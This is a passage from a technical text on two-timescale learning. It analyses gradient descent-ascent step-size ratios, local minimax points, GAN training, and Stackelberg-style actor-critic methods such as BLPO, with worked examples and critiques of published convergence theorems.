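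The actor can also weight states incorrectly, which can reverse the direction of its update even when the critic is exact. Suppose a first choice, with its own parameters, sends an episode to state A or state B. In both states, the policy takes a particular action with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, using the same parameter $\theta$. That action is worth 1 more than the alternative in A and 1 less in B. If the current policy reaches A 70% of the time, the slope of the return at $\theta=0$ is $0.25\times(0.7-0.3)=0.1$. If the actor updates on old data in which A appears only 30% of the time, its update direction is $-0.1$.

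An actor that weights all steps of an episode equally makes a subtler error of the same type, because the theorem weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Suppose every episode visits $s_0$ and then $s_1$, and one parameter $\theta$ controls an action that gives reward $-0.95$ in $s_0$ and $+1$ in $s_1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the slope at $\theta=0$ is $0.25\times(-0.95+0.9)=-0.0125$. Without the factor $\gamma^t$, it is $+0.0125$.

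The sampled grid experiment of Wen and colleagues has this feature. Episodes lasted 300 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, so $d_\theta$ puts about 65% of its weight on the first ten steps, while their buffer of stored transitions gives those steps about 3%. With a separate softmax parameter for every state and action, the wrong weights rescale the update in each state without reversing it. A neural network shares parameters across states, so the wrong weights can reverse its update. Konda and Tsitsiklis avoid the problem by using average cost, for which the state frequencies in one continuous run converge to the correct weights.

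## The same analysis in gradient descent-ascent

In a zero-sum game, the leader's extra gradient term vanishes once the follower plays its best response, so the step sizes alone decide whether the slow player acts as a leader. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the standard algorithm for such games. It tackles the minimax problem $\min_x\max_y f(x,y)$ by moving both variables along gradients of the same function:

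$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\beta\,\partial_xf(x_k,y_k),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\alpha\,\partial_yf(x_k,y_k),\qquad \tau=\alpha/\beta.$$

Training a classifier to withstand tampered images is one such problem. The classifier's parameters are $x$, and $y$ is the tampering an adversary chooses to increase the classifier's error.

The minimiser $x$ is the slow variable and takes the actor's place. The maximiser $y$ takes the critic's. With $x$ fixed, $y$ climbs $f(x,\cdot)$ towards its best response $y^*(x)$, where $f$ reaches the worst value the minimiser can face:

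$$\phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y).$$

The reduced equation is therefore gradient descent on the worst case, $x'=-\partial_xf(x,y^*(x))=-\nabla\phi(x)$. If the conditions of Borkar's theorem hold, GDA with a growing timescale ratio converges to the minimum of $\phi$.

### An optimum that equal steps miss

Let $f(x,y)=-1.5x^2+2xy-0.5y^2$. The follower's best response is $y^*(x)=2x$, so $\phi(x)=0.5x^2$ and the leader's optimum is $x=0$. But $f$ curves downwards in $x$, so if the leader moves from 0 to 0.1 and $y$ stays at 0, $f$ falls to $-0.015$. When the follower responds with $y=0.2$, $f$ rises to 0.005, so $x=0$ is the leader's best choice only because the follower responds.

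On the slow clock, GDA follows

$$x'=3x-2y,\qquad y'=\tau(2x-y),$$

with trace $3-\tau$ and determinant $\tau$, so it converges exactly when $\tau>3$. The table also gives the largest step $\beta$ at which the discrete updates converge. It comes from a formula in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, which takes the smallest value of $2|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|/|\lambda|^2$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$.

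| $\tau$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour | Largest $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, twice | divergence | none |
| 3 | $\pm1.73i$ | endless cycle | none |
| 4 | $-0.5\pm1.94i$ | inward spiral | 0.25 |
| 9 | $-3$, twice | convergence without a spiral | 0.67 |
| 100 | $-1.04$ and $-96$ | close to descent on $\phi$ | 0.021 |

Just above the threshold, the steps must be tiny because the spiral barely contracts. At $\tau=100$, the leader's step must be small because the follower's step is a hundred times as large and cannot exceed about 2. The best ratio is therefore between the smallest that converges and the largest available.

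The earlier linear example with threshold 2 is also GDA in disguise. Writing $x=\theta$ and $y=\sqrt3\,w$ turns it into GDA on $-x^2+\sqrt3\,xy-0.5y^2$.

### Why no ratio helps $f=xy$

For $f(x,y)=xy$, the equations are $x'=-y$ and $y'=\tau x$. The quantity $\tau x^2+y^2$ is constant along a solution, so the pair circles the origin forever at every $\tau$. With discrete steps, each update multiplies this quantity by $1+\alpha\beta$, so the pair spirals outwards.

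In the game $xy$, the follower has no unique best response. If $x$ is not zero, $y$ can raise $f$ without limit, and if $x=0$, every $y$ is equally good. This violates the condition in Borkar's theorem that the fast equation have exactly one attracting point for each value of the slow variable. In the quadratic example, a large enough ratio keeps $y$ near its attracting point, but a faster follower cannot help in the game $xy$ because no such point exists.

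Letting the ratio grow does not help either. With $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k=1/k$, the swings of $x$ shrink like $\tau^{-1/4}$ and those of $y$ grow like $\tau^{1/4}$, so the iterates are unbounded. Between step 1,000 and step one million, the swings of $x$ halve and those of $y$ double.

A little curvature in $y$ is enough to make GDA converge. For $f=xy-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}y^2$ with $\varepsilon>0$, the best response is $y^*(x)=x/\varepsilon$. The trace $-\tau\varepsilon$ is negative and the determinant $\tau$ is positive, so GDA converges at every ratio $\tau$.

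*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) gets a similar effect without changing the solution. It adds a correction $-s(y-v)$ to the maximiser's update, where $v$ is a slow variable that moves towards $y$. In the game $xy$, the fast equation then has the single resting point $y=v+x/s$. If $v$ moves at speed $c(y-v)$, the reduced equations are

$$x'=-v-x/s,\qquad v'=cx/s,$$

with trace $-1/s$ and determinant $c/s$, so they lead to the origin for any positive $s$ and $c$.

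### Local minimax points

In the quadratic example, the origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because the minimiser could lower $f$ if $y$ stayed fixed. Most earlier work had used local Nash equilibria as the goal for GDA. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argued that this is the wrong goal when one player moves first, and that local Nash equilibria may not exist. For $f=\sin(x+y)$, the second derivatives in $x$ and $y$ are always equal, so no point is a strict minimum in $x$ and a strict maximum in $y$.

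They call $(x^*,y^*)$ a local minimax point if it meets two conditions. First, $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*,\cdot)$. Second, after the leader moves by any distance up to $\delta$, the follower can make $f$ at least $f(x^*,y^*)$ by choosing a point within $h(\delta)$ of $y^*$. The distance $h(\delta)$ must shrink to zero with $\delta$ but may be much larger than $\delta$.

There is a simple sufficient test at a point where both gradients are zero:

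$$\partial^2_{yy}f<0,\qquad \partial^2_{xx}f-\partial^2_{xy}f\,(\partial^2_{yy}f)^{-1}\,\partial^2_{yx}f>0.$$

For vectors, the inequalities mean negative definite and positive definite, respectively. The second expression is the curvature of $\phi$. In the quadratic example it is $-3+4=1$, even though $\partial^2_{xx}f$ is $-3$. Points that pass the test are strict local minimax points, which are the same as the differential Stackelberg equilibria defined earlier for general games.

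The best solution overall can fail a local definition. Jin and colleagues use the function $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $x$ limited to $[-1,1]$ and $y$ to $[-2\pi,2\pi]$. At $x=0$ the follower does equally well with $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$, and moving $x$ either way lets it gain, so $x=0$ minimises $\phi$. But if $y$ starts near $\pi$, GDA carries $x$ past zero to $-1$, where $f$ is about 0.39. The worst case there is about 1.65, with $y$ near $-\pi$, but a follower that only climbs from its current position never finds that response.

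### What a fixed ratio can and cannot do

No single ratio works for every function. The functions

$$f_a(x,y)=-\tfrac a2x^2+\sqrt{a+1}\,xy-\tfrac12y^2$$

all have $\phi(x)=0.5x^2$, and GDA converges on them only if $\tau>a$. For any fixed ratio, some $a$ exceeds it.

GDA can also converge to a point that is wrong for the leader if the ratio is too small. Reversing the sign of the first example gives $f=1.5x^2-2xy+0.5y^2$ and reverses the GDA flow, so the origin now attracts $(x,y)$ when $\tau<3$ and repels it when $\tau>3$. The origin minimises $f$ in $y$, so it is the worst point for the maximiser if $x$ stays fixed. It does solve the game $\max_y\min_x f$, in which $y$ moves first and $x$ responds, and $x$ is in effect the follower when the ratio is small.

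Jin and colleagues show that both problems disappear as the ratio goes to infinity. In that limit, the stable points of GDA are the strict local minimax points, except possibly for degenerate points where $\partial^2_{yy}f$ is singular. They interpret the limit as GDA whose ratio grows very slowly without bound, which is the two-timescale schedule in the strict sense.

Tanner Fiez and Lillian Ratliff showed in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite ratio is enough near any one solution. If both gradients are zero at a point and neither matrix in the test above is singular, then the point is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite $\tau^*$ such that it is stable for every $\tau>\tau^*$. If such a point is stable at equal steps but is not a strict local minimax point, it becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

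Their method also computes $\tau^*$. With one variable per player, GDA loses stability when the trace is zero. With more variables, it loses stability when a pair of eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis at $\pm i\omega$, where the two sum to zero. A matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of all such pairs therefore has zero determinant at that point. This determinant is a polynomial in $\tau$, and $\tau^*$ is its largest positive root, or zero if it has none. In their example with two variables per player, $\tau^*=2$. The formula for the ratio above which a wrong point becomes unstable is not exact, so the point may lose stability at a smaller ratio.

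With noisy gradients, the result needs only one step-size sequence that meets the Robbins-Monro conditions, and the follower uses that sequence multiplied by a constant $\tau$. The theorem as printed states local convergence for every positive $\tau$, but its proof requires $\tau>\tau^*$, and the first quadratic example shows that this requirement is necessary. Fiez and Ratliff prefer a constant ratio because, in their account, the follower settles too quickly and training stalls when $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ goes to zero.

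These guarantees are local. The region from which GDA converges can be arbitrarily small, and the theorems do not rule out cycles elsewhere. Computing $\tau^*$ also requires the second derivatives at the solution, which the user does not have before finding it.

### How large a ratio from any starting point

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, gave step sizes that work from any starting point. They assume that $f$ has $\ell$-Lipschitz gradients and that $f(x,\cdot)$ is $\mu$-strongly concave, but $f$ need not be convex in $x$. With the condition number $\kappa=\ell/\mu$, they use $\alpha$ of order $1/\ell$ and $\beta$ of order $1/(\kappa^2\ell)$, so $\tau$ is of order $\kappa^2$.

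One factor of $\kappa$ in $\kappa^2$ comes from how far the best response moves, and the other from how slowly the follower tracks it. The best response moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as $x$, or about $\kappa\beta|\nabla\phi|$ per step at most. The follower closes a fraction of about $\alpha\mu=1/\kappa$ of its gap per step, which leaves a lag of up to about $\kappa^2\beta|\nabla\phi|$. This changes the leader's gradient by up to $\ell$ times the lag. To ensure the leader still moves downhill on $\phi$, $\ell\kappa^2\beta$ must be below 1. The full proof couples the two errors through a pair of inequalities like those in the small-gain argument.

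With exact gradients, GDA needs on the order of $\kappa^2\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations to visit a point with $|\nabla\phi|\le\epsilon$. With noisy gradients, it needs on the order of $\kappa^3\epsilon^{-4}$, using batches of about $\kappa/\epsilon^2$ samples. Here $\epsilon$ bounds the gradient norm, while in the single-timescale actor-critic bounds it bounds the squared norm, so $\epsilon^{-4}$ here corresponds to $\epsilon^{-2}$ there. The guarantee covers an iterate drawn at random from the run, not the last one.

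If $f(x,\cdot)$ is concave but not strongly concave, the best response can jump. For $f=xy$ with $y$ limited to $[-1,1]$, it jumps from 1 to $-1$ as $x$ falls through zero, and $\phi(x)=|x|$. In continuous time, $x$ ends up swinging between $-1/\sqrt\tau$ and $1/\sqrt\tau$, so a ratio of $\tau=100$ keeps it within 0.1 of the optimum, and greater accuracy requires a larger ratio. A ratio of order $1/\epsilon^2$ suffices in this example, while Lin and colleagues' general theorem uses order $1/\epsilon^4$ with exact gradients. The theorem needs order $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations, or $\epsilon^{-8}$ with noisy gradients. Because the best response can jump, the proof tracks how far $f$ is below $\phi$ instead of how far $y$ is from the best response.

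Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to resist tampered images on three datasets. GDA used step sizes of $5\times10^{-5}$ for the classifier and $10^{-3}$ for the tampering. The rival method used $10^{-3}$ for both but took 20 ascent steps for each descent step, so both methods had a nominal timescale ratio of 20. GDA was consistently more accurate for the same computing time, so many small leader steps worked better than occasional large ones at the same ratio.

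Results from 2026 show how much of this separation is necessary. They replace strong concavity with the weaker Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality,

$$\tfrac12|\partial_yf(x,y)|^2\ge\mu\,\big(\phi(x)-f(x,y)\big),$$

which ensures that the follower's slope is zero only at a best response. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructed a smooth function on a square that satisfies such a condition for both players and has a single resting point. From a whole region of starting points, equal-speed GDA in continuous time still circles that point for ever. It converges only from nearby. A well-behaved follower is thus not enough without a sufficient ratio.

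Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, extends this to discrete steps and larger ratios. For every ratio up to a constant times $\kappa^2$, Ha constructs a game in which GDA never gets near a stationary point, even with exact gradients. The leader has two variables and the follower five, and $\phi$ is a quadratic bowl.

The construction starts from a game that cycles at equal steps and stretches the $y$ axis by $\sqrt\tau$, which turns equal-step GDA into GDA with ratio $\tau$. The game is linear in $x$, so the stretch raises $\kappa$ only by a factor of $\sqrt\tau$. GDA can therefore fail to converge on a game with condition number $\kappa$ at ratios up to order $\kappa^2$. In the quadratic family $f_a$, the leader's own curvature does not shrink with the stretch, so $\kappa$ rises by the full factor $\tau$ and the threshold is only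 of order $\kappa$. For $a=3$, $\kappa$ is about 4.2 and the threshold is 3, while the cautious choice of $\kappa^2$ is about 18. According to Ha, Haochuan Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that order $\kappa$ is also sufficient for local convergence when the follower's problem is strongly concave.

Ratios above order $\kappa^2$ are wasteful, because the leader's steps shrink and progress slows in proportion. The best fixed ratio is therefore of order $\kappa^2$, and GDA then needs

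$$\kappa^2\ell\,\epsilon^{-2}+\kappa^4\ell\sigma^2\epsilon^{-4}$$

samples, up to constants and the starting error, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. No choice of fixed ratio and non-increasing steps improves this order. A modified method called Smoothed-AGDA reduces the powers of $\kappa$ from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. At $\kappa=100$, that divides the noise term by about 10,000, ignoring logarithms.

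| Follower's problem | Ratio | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave, start near a strict local minimax point | order $\kappa$, necessary in the worst case | convergence to that point |
| Strongly concave, any start | order $\kappa^2$ is enough (Lin and colleagues) | a visit to a near-stationary point of $\phi$ |
| PŁ, any start | order $\kappa^2$, necessary in the worst case (Ha) | the same |
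| Concave on a bounded set, exact gradients | order $1/\epsilon^4$ is enough (Lin and colleagues) | the same, with a smoothed version of $\phi$ |
| Linear and unbounded, as in $xy$ | none | nothing |

Ha's lower bound does not settle the second row. Its games are linear in $x$, and if they were also strongly concave in $y$, GDA with equal step sizes could not cycle on them. So it is a separate question whether a strongly concave follower also needs a step-size ratio of order $\kappa^2$ to converge from any starting point.

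### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known use of two learning rates in a minimax problem is the generative adversarial network (GAN). A discriminator network learns to distinguish real images from those a generator network makes out of random numbers, and the generator learns to fool it. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave each network its own learning rate so that the discriminator could keep up with the generator. They took the approach from Prasad and colleagues' analysis of actor-critic learning, in which the critic learns faster than the actor.

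Their convergence proof applies Borkar's theorem and needs only local attracting points. It assumes Lipschitz gradients, which excludes networks with ReLU activations because ReLU's slope jumps at zero. It also assumes bounded parameters, which they expect the objective or a weight-decay term to ensure. The two losses need not be negatives of each other. They also cover the Adam optimiser by treating it as a heavy ball rolling with friction.

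The title's claim of convergence to a local Nash equilibrium is too strong. The first quadratic example satisfies the assumptions on the gradients and on both differential equations, and GDA with a growing ratio converges to the origin. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the minimiser can lower $f$ by changing only its own variable. For a zero-sum GAN, the argument supports convergence to a local minimax point.

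To compare the two training methods, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images in the features of an image classifier. A lower distance is better. To check the measure, they added noise, blur, black rectangles and other disturbances to real images, and the distance rose steadily with each. Training with two learning rates outperformed conventional training on four image collections (faces, small photographs, house numbers and bedrooms) and on a text benchmark.

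Heusel and colleagues searched for learning rates at which the generator disturbed the discriminator only a little. Learning rates do not translate directly into such disturbances, and Heusel and colleagues note that the generator's rate can sometimes be the higher one. Fiez and Ratliff later trained GANs on faces and small photographs, with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. They found that the ratio of the learning rates and the strength of the penalty trade off against each other, so tuning only one of them can mislead.

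Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, had shown that a GAN can be viewed as an actor-critic method in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward. *Model-based actor-critic* (2020) summarises the mapping. The actor sees no state, and its action sets every pixel of an image. The environment shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. The critic acts as the discriminator by predicting the reward from the image. It usually minimises a cross-entropy loss instead of a squared TD error.

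Because the image shown is random, the actor's average reward is the same whatever it draws, and the true policy gradient is zero. An actor like Konda and Tsitsiklis's would never learn here. The generator learns because it follows the partial gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image. The similarity therefore extends to the fast learner and the step sizes but not to the policy gradient theorem.

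### Where the analogy stops

Zheng and colleagues describe ordinary actor-critic learning as gradient descent-ascent. One learner ascends while the other descends, but on different functions.

In general games, a finite threshold for $\tau$ also exists, provided the fast equation and the reduced equation are both stable and no eigenvalue is zero. Control theorists knew this from singularly perturbed systems long before GANs. In a zero-sum game, stability of the reduced equation also means that the leader is at a minimum of $\phi$. This can fail in other games, as in the earlier example where a partial-gradient leader settles at 0 although its best choice is $-1$.

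Strict Nash equilibria can also be unstable when the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, continuous-time GDA is stable at every strict local Nash equilibrium, whatever the timescale ratio $\tau$. Suppose instead that the leader's cost is $\theta^2/2-2\theta w$ and the follower's is $w^2/2-2\theta w$. The origin is a strict Nash equilibrium because each cost curves upwards in its own player's variable. But the equations $\theta'=-\theta+2w$ and $w'=\tau(2\theta-w)$ have determinant $-3\tau$, so the origin is unstable at every ratio.

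The critic's update is usually not the gradient of any function, and this affects even a critic that learns alone. When $x$ is frozen, the GDA follower climbs $f(x,\cdot)$, so $f$ measures its progress, and with small steps it cannot spiral around its target. A TD critic can spiral even with small steps. For example, when a policy visits three states in a fixed cycle and the critic uses a table of values and a known average reward, the errors in the value differences evolve with eigenvalues $-0.5\pm0.29i$, so they oscillate as they shrink. Oscillation in a frozen-actor test therefore does not by itself show that the critic's step is too large.

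The minimax bounds also assume independent samples from a fixed distribution. An actor's samples come from a single run, so they are correlated, and their distribution changes with the policy. The GDA theorems therefore don't guarantee that an actor-critic method converges with a step-size ratio of order $\kappa^2$, even when we can estimate $\kappa$ for the critic.

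## Adding the leader's extra gradient term

An actor whose partial gradient leaves out part of the leader's gradient can compute the missing part explicitly. Zheng and colleagues give a general recipe for this. It takes an existing actor-critic method, replaces the leader's partial gradient with the total derivative, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. The actor maximises the critic's estimate of the return, $f_1(\theta,w)$, and the critic minimises a squared prediction error, $f_2(\theta,w)$. If the actor leads, it moves along

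$$\partial_\theta f_1-\big(\partial^2_{w\theta}f_2\big)^\top\big(\partial^2_{ww}f_2\big)^{-1}\partial_wf_1,$$

while the critic, as the follower, takes ordinary gradient steps on its own loss.

### Choosing the leader

The critic can lead instead. Its update then accounts for how its parameters change the actor's best response, and contains the inverse of $\partial^2_{\theta\theta}f_1$. This resembles Q-learning, where the policy chooses the actions with the highest current value estimates. When the critic evaluates the current policy, the actor is the natural leader. The choice is less clear for methods that learn from stored transitions, so Zheng and colleagues tried both orders for those.

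The follower should be the learner with the better-behaved problem, because the formula inverts the follower's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its objective. The squared error of a linear critic is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, provided that no features are redundant. The actor's objective often lacks this shape. In the simplest case, $f_1=w\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the best $\theta$ jumps from $-1$ to $1$ as $w$ goes from negative to positive. The second derivative of $f_1$ in $\theta$ is zero everywhere, so the formula for a leading critic would divide by zero.

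### Computing the update

A critic network with two hidden layers of 256 units has roughly 70,000 parameters, so its Hessian $H=\partial^2_{ww}f_2$ has about five billion entries. The algorithm avoids ever forming this matrix. With the actor as leader, each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient $b=\partial_wf_1$, which measures how the actor's objective depends on each critic parameter.
2. Solve $(H+\lambda I)\,v=b$ for $v$, where $\lambda\ge0$ is a regularisation constant.
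3. Differentiate the number $v^\top\partial_wf_2$ with respect to $\theta$, holding $v$ fixed, and subtract the result from $\partial_\theta f_1$.
4. Move $\theta$ along this difference, then take $m$ ordinary gradient steps on the critic's loss.

For step 2, Zheng and colleagues use conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that needs only products of $H$ with vectors. The product $Hu$ is the derivative of the number $u^\top\partial_wf_2$ with respect to $w$, and computing it takes about as much computation as 1.5 gradients. With ten iterations, a leader update therefore takes about 15 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training took only about twice as long, because simulating the environment takes most of the time.

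Step 3 is harder when the critic learns from the current policy's data, because software cannot differentiate a batch's dependence on $\theta$, as with Stack-AC. Zheng and colleagues therefore derive a policy gradient theorem for the critic's loss. Suppose the critic minimises the mean of $e^2$ over starting states and actions, where $e=Q_\theta(s_0,a_0)-Q_w(s_0,a_0)$ is its error. Then

$$\nabla_\theta f_2=\mathbb{E}\Big[e^2\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_0|s_0)+2e\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\,Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

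The $e^2$ term appears because the policy chooses the actions at which the loss evaluates the critic's error. The sum appears because later actions change the true value, which is the critic's target. Differentiating again with respect to $w$, which appears only in $e$, gives the mixed derivative.

The printed theorem omits the factor 2, which appears in the proof. The two-step chain from earlier confirms that the factor is needed. If the critic's value for the start state is 0, its loss is $(0.9\,\sigma(\theta))^2$, with slope 0.2025 at $\theta=0$. Without the 2, the formula gives half this slope.

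Methods that learn from stored transitions avoid this difficulty. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), for example, the actor is deterministic and the critic fits the target $r+\gamma Q_{\text{target}}(s',\pi_\theta(s'))$, where $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a target network like TD3's. Since $\theta$ appears explicitly in the target, software can differentiate the target with respect to $\theta$ directly. However, this captures only one step of the critic's response, because the target network stays fixed. If the critic fits its targets exactly, the extra term is $\gamma$ times the partial gradient at the next state, whereas the full response adds such terms for all later states.

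### An example in which partial gradients cycle

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-step problem. The actor chooses $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$ and receives the reward $-\theta^2/5$, which the critic estimates as $w\theta$. The actor maximises $w\theta$, and the critic minimises $(w\theta+\theta^2/5)^2$, so its best response is $w^*(\theta)=-\theta/5$. The solution is $\theta=w=0$. With partial gradients, the learners follow

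$$\theta'=w,\qquad w'=-2\tau\theta^2\,(w+\theta/5).$$

In the experiment, the pair eventually reached the solution but cycled heavily on the way. The cycling follows from the equations. At the critic's best response, the actor moves at speed $-\theta/5$, which has the right sign but is half the true slope, $-2\theta/5$. The critic recovers at a rate of $2\tau\theta^2$, which vanishes as $\theta$ approaches zero, so the uniform positive definiteness condition fails. Once $|\theta|$ is below about $0.32/\sqrt\tau$, the critic recovers more slowly than the actor moves. A faster critic lowers this threshold, from 0.32 at $\tau=1$ to 0.16 at $\tau=4$, but does not remove it. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiment with a critic four times as fast as the actor, the pair still cycled.

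For the total derivative, the mixed derivative is $4w\theta+6\theta^2/5$, the Hessian is $2\theta^2$ and $\partial_wf_1=\theta$. The actor's equation becomes

$$\theta'=w-\frac{(4w\theta+6\theta^2/5)\,\theta}{2\theta^2}=-w-\tfrac35\theta.$$

The term $-\tfrac35\theta$ damps the actor's motion however slowly the critic learns, so the cycling disappears. For small $\theta$, however, convergence is faster only by a constant factor: $\theta^2$ falls like $0.4/(\tau t)$ with the extra term, and the squared size of the swings falls like $2.7/(\tau t)$ without it. The critic's slow learning near $\theta=0$ limits both rates.

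Zheng and colleagues also tried SAC's entropy bonus in this problem. Both versions then converged much faster, with almost no difference between them. If the bonus acts like a penalty $-\eta\theta^2/2$ on the actor, it adds $-\eta\theta$ to the actor's motion, which is the same kind of damping as the extra term provides.

### The two extremes of regularisation

The constant $\lambda$ interpolates between the total derivative, which the actor follows at $\lambda=0$, and the actor's partial gradient, which it follows as $\lambda\to\infty$ and $v$ goes to zero. In a direction of the critic's parameter space where the critic's loss has curvature $h$, the solver uses $1/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $1/h$, so a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of the exact response remains.

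| Curvature $h$ | $\lambda=50$ | $\lambda=500$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 9% |
| 500 | 91% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda=0$ for the one task with discrete actions and $\lambda=500$ for all the others. With $\lambda=500$, the extra term remained significant mainly in directions where the critic's loss curves steeply.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Zheng and colleagues' convergence theorem covers updates that combine the extra term with separated timescales. They claim that, under much the same conditions on the updates, noise and step sizes as in Borkar's theorem, a pair that starts close enough to a stable differential Stackelberg equilibrium converges to it with probability one. Their argument works for runs that stay inside the equilibrium's region of attraction, but unbounded noise can push a run out of that region, so the theorem is too strong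 as stated.

The theorem also requires unbiased estimates of the total derivative, which the algorithms do not have. It does not cover the one-step example either, because a differential Stackelberg equilibrium needs a positive follower Hessian, and the Hessian in that example, $2\theta^2$, is zero at the solution.

### Tests on control tasks

Zheng and colleagues added the extra term to three algorithms and tested them on simulated control tasks, most of which involved robots. They used the same networks and other settings with and without the extra term. *Certifiable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2021) lists the tasks for each algorithm.

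| Base algorithm | Tasks | Result with the actor as leader |
|---|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic, 1 or 80 critic steps per actor step | CartPole, Reacher, Hopper, Walker2d | Best on all four tasks, with 80 critic steps |
| DDPG | HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d | Clearly better than DDPG on all four |
| SAC | Same as for DDPG | As good as SAC or better, with smaller gains |

With the critic as leader, DDPG improved on most tasks but not on Walker2d. The actor was the better leader in every comparison. The SAC result fits the one-step example, where the entropy bonus had already removed most of the cycling.

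The evidence for the size of the gains is limited. Zheng and colleagues report learning curves but give neither a table of final returns nor the number of random seeds. Plain actor-critic also learned little on Hopper and Walker2d, where its returns stayed near 150 or below while SAC's reached the thousands. An improvement on such a weak baseline may not carry over to a stronger one.

The most informative result comes from CartPole, where the version with the extra term and one critic step beat plain actor-critic with 80 critic steps. By the estimate above, one round takes about 16 gradient computations with the extra term and 81 without it, so on that task adding the term worked better than more critic training and took less computation.

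### Nesting the critic and sampling the Hessian

Prakash and colleagues suspected that conjugate gradient was limiting these methods. Neural network Hessians tend to have many eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones. Conjugate gradient converges slowly on such matrices, and rounding errors can accumulate. Their algorithm, Bilevel Policy Optimization (BLPO), uses a different solver and trains the critic more between actor updates.

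The formula for the extra term assumes the critic is at its best response. BLPO therefore gives the critic several gradient steps before each actor step, starting from its previous parameters. This warm start helps because a small change in the policy moves the best response only a little. In the experiments, the critic took 3 steps per actor step on continuous tasks and 10 on discrete ones. Its learning rate was $10^{-3}$ and the actor's was $2.5\times10^{-4}$, so the nominal timescale ratio was 12 on continuous tasks and 40 on discrete ones, compared with 1 for the PPO baseline.

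The Nyström method replaces conjugate gradient. It picks $q$ of the critic's parameters at random and computes the corresponding columns of $H$, each of which costs one Hessian-vector product. Let $C$ hold these columns, and let $B$ be the $q\times q$ block where they meet the rows of the same parameters. Then

$$H\approx H_q=C\,B^{-1}C^\top.$$

For example, take

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=4,\qquad H_q=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

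The approximation reproduces the sampled column and row exactly and gets the remaining entry wrong. It is exact everywhere if $H$ has rank $q$ and the sampled columns span its range. An algebraic identity then gives the regularised inverse without any large matrix inversion:

$$(H_q+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda I-\frac1{\lambda^2}\,C\Big(B+\frac1\lambda C^\top C\Big)^{-1}C^\top.$$

The method only needs to invert a $q\times q$ matrix, and Prakash and colleagues use $q=5$ and $\lambda=50$. If the Hessian $H$ has no negative curvature, the solution $v$ is never longer than $|b|/\lambda$, even when $H$ is nearly singular. In a test on 100 small random networks, a few conjugate gradient solutions were so far off that they pulled the mean error above the range of typical errors.

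The method's weakness is that it uses $1/\lambda$ in directions the sampled columns miss, whatever the true curvature. For example, with $\lambda = 50$, if it misses a direction with curvature 500, it uses $1/50$ instead of $1/550$ and overstates the critic's response there by a factor of 11.

### What is proved with a linear critic

The convergence theorem for BLPO's general scheme assumes that the follower's loss is strongly convex with condition number $\kappa$. The follower takes on the order of $\kappa$ steps per leader step, and the leader's step size is of order $1/\kappa^3$. With high probability, the average squared gradient norm is below $\epsilon$ after on the order of $\kappa^3/\epsilon$ leader steps. Prakash and colleagues show that the critic's loss in an actor-critic method is strongly convex if the critic is linear and the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ is positive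 definite, where $\Delta\phi=\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s')$.

This falls well short of a guarantee for the algorithm they ran:

- The theorem requires more Hessian columns than exist. The number is of order $p\log(1/\delta)/(\epsilon/2)^4$ for a critic with $p$ parameters and a failure probability of order $\delta$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ that is 160,000 columns per parameter, before the logarithm and constants. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the problem fades for large matrices, but the requirement grows in proportion to $p$. The experiments use five columns.
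- The gradients in the theorem are exact, and the only randomness comes from the choice of columns. Sampled experience is outside its scope.
- The proof compares the Nyström solution with the regularised inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, so it doesn't count the error from $\lambda$ itself. The table above shows how large that error can be at $\lambda=50$.
- The proof of strong convexity replaces the stated loss, the squared distance to the true values, with the squared TD error. When transitions are random, these two losses generally have different minimisers.

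The theorem also requires a single strong-convexity constant that holds for all policies. This is another uniform definiteness condition, which a nearly deterministic policy can violate.

### The comparison with PPO

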